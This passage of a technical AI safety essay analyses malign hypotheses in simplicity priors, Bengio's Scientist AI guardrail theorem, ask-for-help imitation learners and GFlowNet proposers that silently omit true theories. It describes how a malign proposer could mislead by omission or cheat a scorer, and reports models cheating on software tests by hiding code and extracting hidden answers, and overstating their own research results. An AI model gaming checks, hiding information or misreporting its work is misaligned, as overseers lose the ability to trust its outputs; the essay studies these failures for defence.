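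In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a prior that draws the laws of a universe from a simplicity prior, then draws a large, randomly wired machine to read the data out of that universe. Every hypothesis gets a generous budget for the reading machine, so agents gain little by making their output easy to find. Christiano was wary because a designer would have to anticipate every such advantage, and agents could exploit any that the designer missed. Kosoy thought many flaws would be harmless, since agents who evolved in universes that a flawed prior favors would tend to target other universes of that kind.

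### From weight to influence

A class can contain a malign hypothesis that barely affects the learner's predictions. If triggered variants have a millionth of the total weight, they can change an averaged forecast by at most one part in a million. If the learner uses only its single best hypothesis, the variants have no effect unless one moves even slightly ahead of the honest hypothesis, in which case it determines every answer. Christiano suspects that efficient learners, including neural networks, mostly run one hypothesis at a time.

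Small weights are more dangerous when another system searches for outputs that serve a goal. Companies often train a language model by reinforcement learning while penalizing it for straying from a base model that only predicts. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty is unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian predictor. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor gives some probability to actions that the person it models would never take, and the trained agent can exploit this.

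Suppose the base model gives a harmful action a probability of 2^(−20) because of a triggered variant. An agent that chooses that action with certainty incurs a penalty of 20 bits, which a large reward could easily outweigh. If the base model then treats the action as evidence about the person, it will shift its weight toward the variant, and the penalty for the next harmful action may be close to zero.

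### The argument from volume

Bengio asks how common dangerous predictors are among all possible ones. In a 2025 talk, he used Go as an example. At each turn, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough to beat a reasonable opponent, and a game takes about 100 such moves. A policy that chooses moves at random therefore wins with probability of about 0.01^100, or 10^(−200). Bengio proposes the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 664 bits, as a measure of agency. Predictors that could reliably steer the world toward a difficult goal would be similarly rare, so training should be very unlikely to produce one by chance.

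Bengio and colleagues turned this into a theorem about a predictor that screens its own outputs for harm. At any point in training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

Among randomly initialized networks grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any group.

In the paper's chatbot example, the guardrail has to miss 10,000 dangerous turns. If 1 percent of the predictors in a group missed any given turn, and the misses were independent, a fraction of only 10^(−20,000) would miss all 10,000. The paper gives this number as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. Once C is defined, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. It is harder to show that C and R are small, and neither can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors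 with a similar loss would show that R is large, but R could still be large if a search found none.

Rarity alone can't keep training from finding dangerous predictors, because good predictors are rare too. A random network has almost no chance of predicting an expert's next 100 Go moves, but training on expert games produces networks that do this quite well. Bengio and colleagues accept that training finds rare predictors when it has a signal to follow. They argue that it has no signal leading to the dangerous ones, because it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. They therefore compare predictors with the same loss.

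The more serious objection is that a pattern can be rare among all functions and still have substantial weight under a prior that favors short programs. The probability of winning 1,000 games of Go by choosing moves at random is about 10^(−200,000). If a program that plays well enough to win all 1,000 games is 100,000 bits long, it has a weight of 2^(−100,000), or about 10^(−30,000). Adding more games makes random success less likely but doesn't make the program longer.

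The 10,000 missed turns could likewise have a single cause, such as a rule in the predictor that reports a low risk whenever a certain trigger is present. Under a simplicity prior, the relevant probability would then be about 2^(−c), perhaps one in a million, rather than 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues distinguish their prior over causal theories, which favors short descriptions, from R, which concerns randomly initialized networks. In an appendix, they add a term for how much more weight the actual starting distribution gives to dangerous predictors than a neutral one would. They suggest that the actual distribution could even give them less weight, because a network whose first answers are all near 50 percent rarely gives false assurances of safety. But Mingard and colleagues found that random networks strongly favor simple functions, which could make a single harmful rule far more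 common than it would be if errors were independent.

The theorem concerns networks that depart from the posterior, so it also doesn't cover malign hypotheses in the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that a guardrail following the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment.

### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

Another approach keeps the rich class but limits what its malign members can do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that learns to imitate a particular person and asks that person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. The agent doesn't need a separate training phase or an environment that can restart after a mistake.

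At each step, the imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

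Suppose one leading hypothesis gives "thanks" a probability of 90 percent and "regards" 10 percent, while another gives them 60 and 40 percent. The imitator uses the lower probability for each word, so it writes "thanks" 60 percent of the time and "regards" 10 percent, and asks the typist the remaining 30 percent of the time. Now suppose a trigger appears, and the honest hypothesis gives secure code a probability of 100 percent while the malign one gives a back door 100 percent. The lower probability is zero for both options, so the imitator always asks the typist, and her answer eliminates the malign hypothesis.

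This works as long as the true hypothesis about the person stays among the leading ones. If its prior weight is w, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to w/100 makes this at least 99 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking tends to zero, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. The second guarantee is loose because, as an event becomes rarer, the bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability.

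They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The class contained about half a million hypotheses about the agent's choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4 percent of the times a client needed a recommendation.

The theorem promises far less than this. With A possible actions, it bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking by

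A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

If all the hypotheses in the example start with equal weight, this comes to about 2 × 10^50, which places no limit on a run of 32,768 steps. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. The designer also has to estimate w to choose α, and the class has to contain an exactly correct hypothesis about the person.

### How many questions the person would have to answer

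For a realistic model of a person, w is extremely small, and Christiano guesses that it is below 2^(−10^14). He describes a case in which the number of questions has to grow like 1/w. There are N hypotheses and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, every wrong hypothesis predicts the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis predicts something other than the right action. Every decision therefore has one hypothesis that disagrees with the rest, and the imitator can't tell whether that hypothesis is the correct one, so it has to ask every time.

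Cohen finds this case unrealistic because most wrong hypotheses would fail on ordinary data long before any dangerous decision. Kosoy proposed a rule that uses this, which *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes for a person who always chooses predictably between two answers. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. For each answer, the system adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. It gives an answer without asking the person only if that answer's total exceeds the other's by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other answer. When the difference is more than ε, removing every malign hypothesis would not change the answer.

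The number of questions is then roughly

log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

At first, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the system has to ask, so each reply removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each reply removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more.

For an honest hypothesis of 1,000 bits, δ is 2^(−1000). If the only malign hypotheses are triggered variants with c = 20, ε is 2^(−1020), and about 1,020 questions are enough. If malign hypotheses are 100 bits shorter than the honest one, the second term alone is 2^100, which is more questions than anyone could answer. So whether asking for help is practical also depends on the disputed question of which hypotheses are shorter.

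Cohen objected that the number of malign hypotheses matters more than their weight, since one question is enough to stop a single malign hypothesis, whatever its weight. Christiano answered that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding meaningless bits to it gives about 2^100 variants that are still shorter than the honest program, and these could all mislead at different times.

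Cohen doubted that malign hypotheses would spread out like this, because one that triggers a question helps the others by wearing down the person's patience but loses its own chance. Christiano replied that if a billion competent malign hypotheses exist and the person will answer only a billion questions, at least one of the best billion or so opportunities will be poorly guarded. Hubinger suggested that the malign hypotheses might all wait until the honest hypothesis was no longer among the leading ones. According to Cohen, a small enough α prevents that, though a smaller α also means more questions.

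Asking also has to be safe. A coding assistant can wait for its user to answer, but a system driving a car may not have time to ask. Christiano also worries that many such systems might stop and ask at the same moment.

There is also no reason to expect a pure imitator to be more capable than the people it imitates, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). An imitator may still be useful as part of a more capable system. For example, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* proposes keeping a reinforcement-learning agent's behavior close to that of an imitator that asks for help, under the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

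When two hypotheses disagree, a predictor like Scientist AI often has nobody to ask. The typist knows what she would write, but no one yet knows whether a new drug will cause harm in twenty years. The system can withhold its answer or wait for the evidence, but it may have to do so on exactly the questions people wanted it to answer.

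## Unrestricted networks that propose and score theories

In Bengio's design, a neural network writes theories in a restricted format and reasons with them. The format limits what a theory can express but not what the network can compute, so a malign process too complicated for any permitted theory could still run inside the network.

### Proposing, scoring and answering

A network in such a system can propose theories and score them by estimating how probable each one is given the data. It can also answer questions directly, using a learned shortcut instead of a long calculation over many theories.

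In the original Scientist AI proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a world model proposes and scores theories. A separate inference machine learns to answer questions, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates. In the later version by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer only proposes theories, while the Predictor scores them and answers questions.

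Suppose a company asks how likely a new heater is to start a fire within two years. The true theory is that a part in the thermostat wears out, which makes the chance 50 percent. A rival theory is that owners caused earlier fires by hanging laundry over their heaters, which would make the chance 1 percent for a careful owner. Given the prior and the data, the correct weights are 0.9 for the true theory and 0.1 for the rival.

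| What goes wrong | Weight of true theory | Weight of rival | Reported chance of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| The proposer leaves out the true theory | None | 1 | 1% |
| The scorer makes the data 1,000 times too improbable under the true theory | 0.009 | 0.991 | 1.4% |
| The shortcut misreports a correct calculation | 0.9 | 0.1 | Any number |

A guardrail that blocks anything with more than a 5 percent chance of harm would stop the sale in the first case, but not in the second or third. The scoring error could be very hard to notice, because over 1,000 fire reports the scorer would only have to lower the true theory's probability for each report by about 0.7 percent. In the last case, every theory and every weight is correct, so inspecting them would not reveal a problem.

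### Theories that nobody proposes

Exact scoring can't correct an omission. If the rival is the only theory on the list, rescaling raises its weight from 0.1 to 1.

The true theory doesn't have to be impossible for the network to propose. If the network proposes it once in a million draws, the chance that a thousand draws include it is

1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^1000,

or about 0.1 percent. A 95 percent chance would take about three million draws. The problem gets worse for theories that need several unusual ideas. If a theory combines ten statements and the network proposes each of them one time in a hundred, the whole theory comes up once in 10^20 draws.

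The output does not show what is missing, and a second run of a thousand draws would almost certainly agree with the first. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation that merely looks plausible will violate the rules of probability somewhere, and that training penalizes such violations. This may catch bad reasoning about the statements the Explainer has proposed, but if it has never proposed the thermostat, the system can still assign consistent probabilities to everything else.

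Bayes' rule also sets no useful limit on how much weight the missing theories should get. Suppose we multiply each proposed theory's prior by its likelihood, and the products add up to 2^(−1000). The other theories have nearly all of the prior, and the calculation doesn't rule out that one of them fits the data much better.

An agent inside the proposer could therefore mislead people without writing any false theories. It could leave out the theory that predicts a fire, and everything people read would still be honest and correctly scored. The rule that an explanation of someone's claim must include whether the claim is true gives some protection. If an engineer once wrote that the thermostat wears out, the system has to consider whether it does. The rule can't help with a theory nobody has written down, and finding such theories is a large part of what people want from an artificial scientist.

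Bengio and colleagues expect a malicious process in the network's weights to either appear in the explanations or raise the training loss. But the explanations can omit the process, and whether the loss rises depends on where training measures the loss.

### Generative flow networks

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests building the inference machine on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given reward. When building a causal graph, for example, each step can add an arrow. If the reward for a theory is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, a perfectly trained network samples theories from the posterior. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) describes an early use of this method to learn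 causal graphs.

A common training method enforces a condition called trajectory balance:

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x).

Here τ is a sequence of steps that ends in theory x, and P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes those steps. Z is the network's estimate of the total reward of all theories. P_B(τ | x) divides a theory's reward among the different ways to build it. For example, a graph with two arrows can be built in two orders, and each order might get half. The loss for one sequence is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

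loss(τ) = (log [Z × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ | x))])².

Suppose the loss is zero for every possible sequence. Adding up the condition over all sequences that end in x gives Z × P(x) = R(x), because the shares P_B add up to one. The network then produces each theory with exactly its posterior probability, without anyone having to list all the theories to calculate their total reward.

In practice, engineers can only compute the loss for the sequences they use in training. Suppose the thermostat theory has a reward of 0.009 and the laundry theory 0.001, and there is one way to build each. The network builds the thermostat theory once in a million attempts and has learned a Z of 0.001 instead of the correct 0.010. The loss is nearly zero for the laundry theory and about 256 for the thermostat theory. If the network trains on its own samples, its average loss is about 0.00026, so training looks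 finished even though the network almost never builds the theory that should get 90 percent of the weight.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Boosted GFlowNets*. If a GFlowNet has zero average loss on its own samples, then under mild conditions its implied rewards are exactly right for the objects it can produce and zero for all others.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, show how much coverage matters when the loss is small but not zero. Let D be the difference between the network's distribution and the correct one, measured by adding the KL divergence in both directions. For trajectory balance, their theorem amounts to

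D ≤ c × √(κ × average loss),

where c is at most 2. The factor κ is large when training rarely visits the sequences on which the network is wrong. For the heaters, κ is about 500,000, so the theorem guarantees only that D is below about 20. The actual value is about 14, and a perfect match would be 0. If training had sampled the two theories equally often, κ would be 1, and the same average loss would guarantee a D of at most about 0.03.

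The usual theoretical requirement is that training gives every sequence some chance of appearing. A chance of one in a million meets that requirement.

### What trained networks miss

These omissions happen in very simple settings. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) describes a task with a single chain of states, where the network either stops or continues at each state. A network that trained on its own samples failed to learn the correct distribution in a reasonable number of steps, because it first had to find the high reward at the far end. If the network is initially as likely to stop as to continue at each state, it takes about a billion attempts on average to reach the end of a 30-step chain.

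Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained GFlowNets to move around a 31-by-31 grid with high rewards in several separate areas. Single networks learned the nearby areas and missed the distant ones. This failure reinforces itself because a network that has found one good area visits it more often, so the distant areas contribute less and less to training. When the rewards formed two rings, the network found only the inner one. A second network, trained on the rewards the first had missed, found the outer ring and cut the error by about 85 percent.

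They also searched for short antimicrobial peptides, counting the distinct ones that a separate model rated as very likely to work. A single network found about 33 on average with no added noise and about 70,000 with a little noise. At the highest noise level, it found about 5,000, while one version of the two-network method found nearly 60,000 and another found only 163. How much a proposer misses can therefore depend on settings that a designer has no obvious way to choose in advance.

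A proposer that writes theories in ordinary language would probably be a language model. According to *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026), language models trained as GFlowNets also tend to collapse onto a few kinds of output, partly because training keeps reusing examples from a tiny part of the search space.

*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, tested networks on designing wheat genotypes with 20 yes-or-no positions. This space has about a million possible genotypes, of which 1,024 are target solutions. Each group of 64 networks made 262 million attempts, about 250 per possible genotype. Networks that shared all their updates found 20 percent of the solutions, independent networks found 31 percent, and the best method found 39 percent. A program that listed every genotype once would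 have found all of them. However, some of the solutions the networks missed may deserve little weight, because the reward also penalizes genotypes that are hard to breed.

These results complicate a claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that more computing power reliably improves accuracy. Younis and colleagues explain that larger batches from the same network mostly repeat what it already produces. If a network reaches a solution with probability ε on each attempt, finding it takes about 1/ε attempts. More computation would eventually be enough, but it could take 10^20 attempts.

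GFlowNets don't always fail like this. In a different test with 1,024 high-reward areas, a combination of four networks matched the target distribution almost exactly. Nobody has tested whether such networks can find a theory of why people write what they write. That problem has far more possibilities and no list of correct answers.

### Theories that look readable but do something else

Even when the proposer supplies a theory that people can read, the theory may not do what it appears to do. This program estimates the risk of a plan with 50 steps:

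```
step_risk = round(0.8 * exposure, 1)
plan_risk = 1 - (1 - step_risk)**50
```

The program rounds the risk of each step to one decimal place. This changes nothing at an exposure of 0.25 or 0.5, so the program matches any records with those values. At an exposure of 0.05, the risk of each step is 4 percent, which the program rounds to zero. It then reports that the whole plan carries no risk, when the correct figure is about 87 percent.

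Without the rounding, the same program would fit the records equally well and be ten characters shorter. At 8 bits per character, an exact scorer would give the shorter version 2^80 times as much weight. But the scorer can compare the two only if the shorter version is proposed.

A capable proposer might also cheat the scorer. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A proposer could exploit a program that scores theories in similar ways. For example, if theories can read files, a one-line "theory" that copies the data file would predict every observation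 perfectly.

Readable prose can also mislead by omission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 report by Owen and Bye from the research group Epoch AI, found that two models' write-ups of their own research overstated the results, mostly by leaving out facts that would have made the methods look less useful or less original.

Neither Sol nor the models in Epoch AI's experiment had the training Bengio proposes, which never rewards a system for the effects of its answers. The evidence is more relevant to his short-term plan, which would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate hypotheses about what could go wrong with a request. The evidence also doesn't show how often a careful reader would catch a flaw that a network had designed to survive inspection. The rounding example suggests that such a flaw could be very small and still determine the answer.

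### Rescoring by a simple program

One remedy is to let the network propose theories but have a short program that people can check score them. The program would measure each theory's length, run the theory on the data and multiply the prior by the likelihood. Answers would come from the resulting weights rather than a learned shortcut. This removes scoring errors and shortcut errors for every proposed theory. It also means a bad theory can do little harm if a much better one has been proposed, as long as the theories can't tamper with the scorer.

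This approach requires theories that a simple program can score. "The thermostat wears out" has no likelihood until someone specifies a mechanism with numbers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that building a formal language that maps onto reality may be impossible, and that researchers have been trying for decades. Bengio and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using natural-language statements, but they then need a network to estimate the probabilities.

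Exact scoring may also take too long. Scoring a theory with 40 unobserved yes-or-no variables means summing over about a trillion combinations of values for each observation, unless the theory's structure allows a quicker method. Designers would be tempted to train a network to approximate the sum, which would bring back the learned shortcut. An exact scorer also applies the prior as given, so a malign theory that really is the shortest would still score highest.

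### Several proposers

If scoring is exact, only one proposer has to find the true theory, so using several networks can help as long as they don't all miss the same theories. People can also add their own theories. If each of five networks independently misses one true theory in ten, all five miss only one in 100,000. But if half of each network's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they will all miss at least one true theory in twenty, however many networks with that blind spot the designer adds.

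Networks trained separately can still make correlated mistakes. Younis and colleagues found that such networks often settle on the same solutions. To counter this, they train a classifier that divides the search space among the networks. The classifier assigns a share f_k(x) of each object x to network k, which trains on the reward R(x) × f_k(x). The shares of each object add up to one, so combining the networks in the right proportions gives the correct distribution if each network has learned its part.

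On the wheat task, dividing the space this way was no better than using independent networks. The improvement to 39 percent came from also having each network send the others the examples that belonged in their regions. On a grid with a few tiny, isolated rewards, adding networks didn't improve any method, because the difficulty was finding any reward at all. A true theory unlike anything in the training data could be just as isolated.

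Accidental blind spots are also easier to fix than deliberate ones. If five networks learned the same hidden goal from the same data, they could all deliberately omit the same theory without communicating. Using different data and different kinds of proposers should reduce this risk, but nobody can calculate by how much.

### Random audits

If exact calculation is too slow for every question, a company could use the shortcut and recalculate a random sample of the answers exactly. If the company chooses the sample after the network has answered, the network can't behave differently on the questions that are checked.

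Random audits usually miss rare errors. If the shortcut gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million, 10,000 audits have about a 1 percent chance of catching one. The company could instead do the full calculation for every high-stakes question, but it would need a reliable way to recognize those questions without using the same network.

An audit that reuses the proposer's list of theories has the same gaps. The shortcut would report a 1 percent chance of fire and the full calculation would confirm it, but neither would account for the thermostat. To test for omissions, the auditor needs a separate source of theories, or past cases where people know which theory was right. Those cases are most useful if the answers were not in the proposer's training data.

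### A time penalty on the network

A designer could also apply the time penalty to the network itself. This might discourage a network that spends extra computation working out how to deceive people, though the earlier doubts about whether deception takes much extra time still apply. As with inner learning, the penalty may have little effect on a program that the network finds and runs only briefly.

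For a proposer, the penalty can make things worse, because leaving out a theory takes no computation. In the heater example, a network that draws a thousand theories will probably miss the true one, while a network that draws three million will probably include it. The larger search takes about 11.5 more doublings of running time, which adds 11.5 bits to its penalty at a penalty strength of 1. To offset this, training would have to reward the network for the theories it finds, which is possible only on questions where the missing theory makes a measurable difference to the loss.
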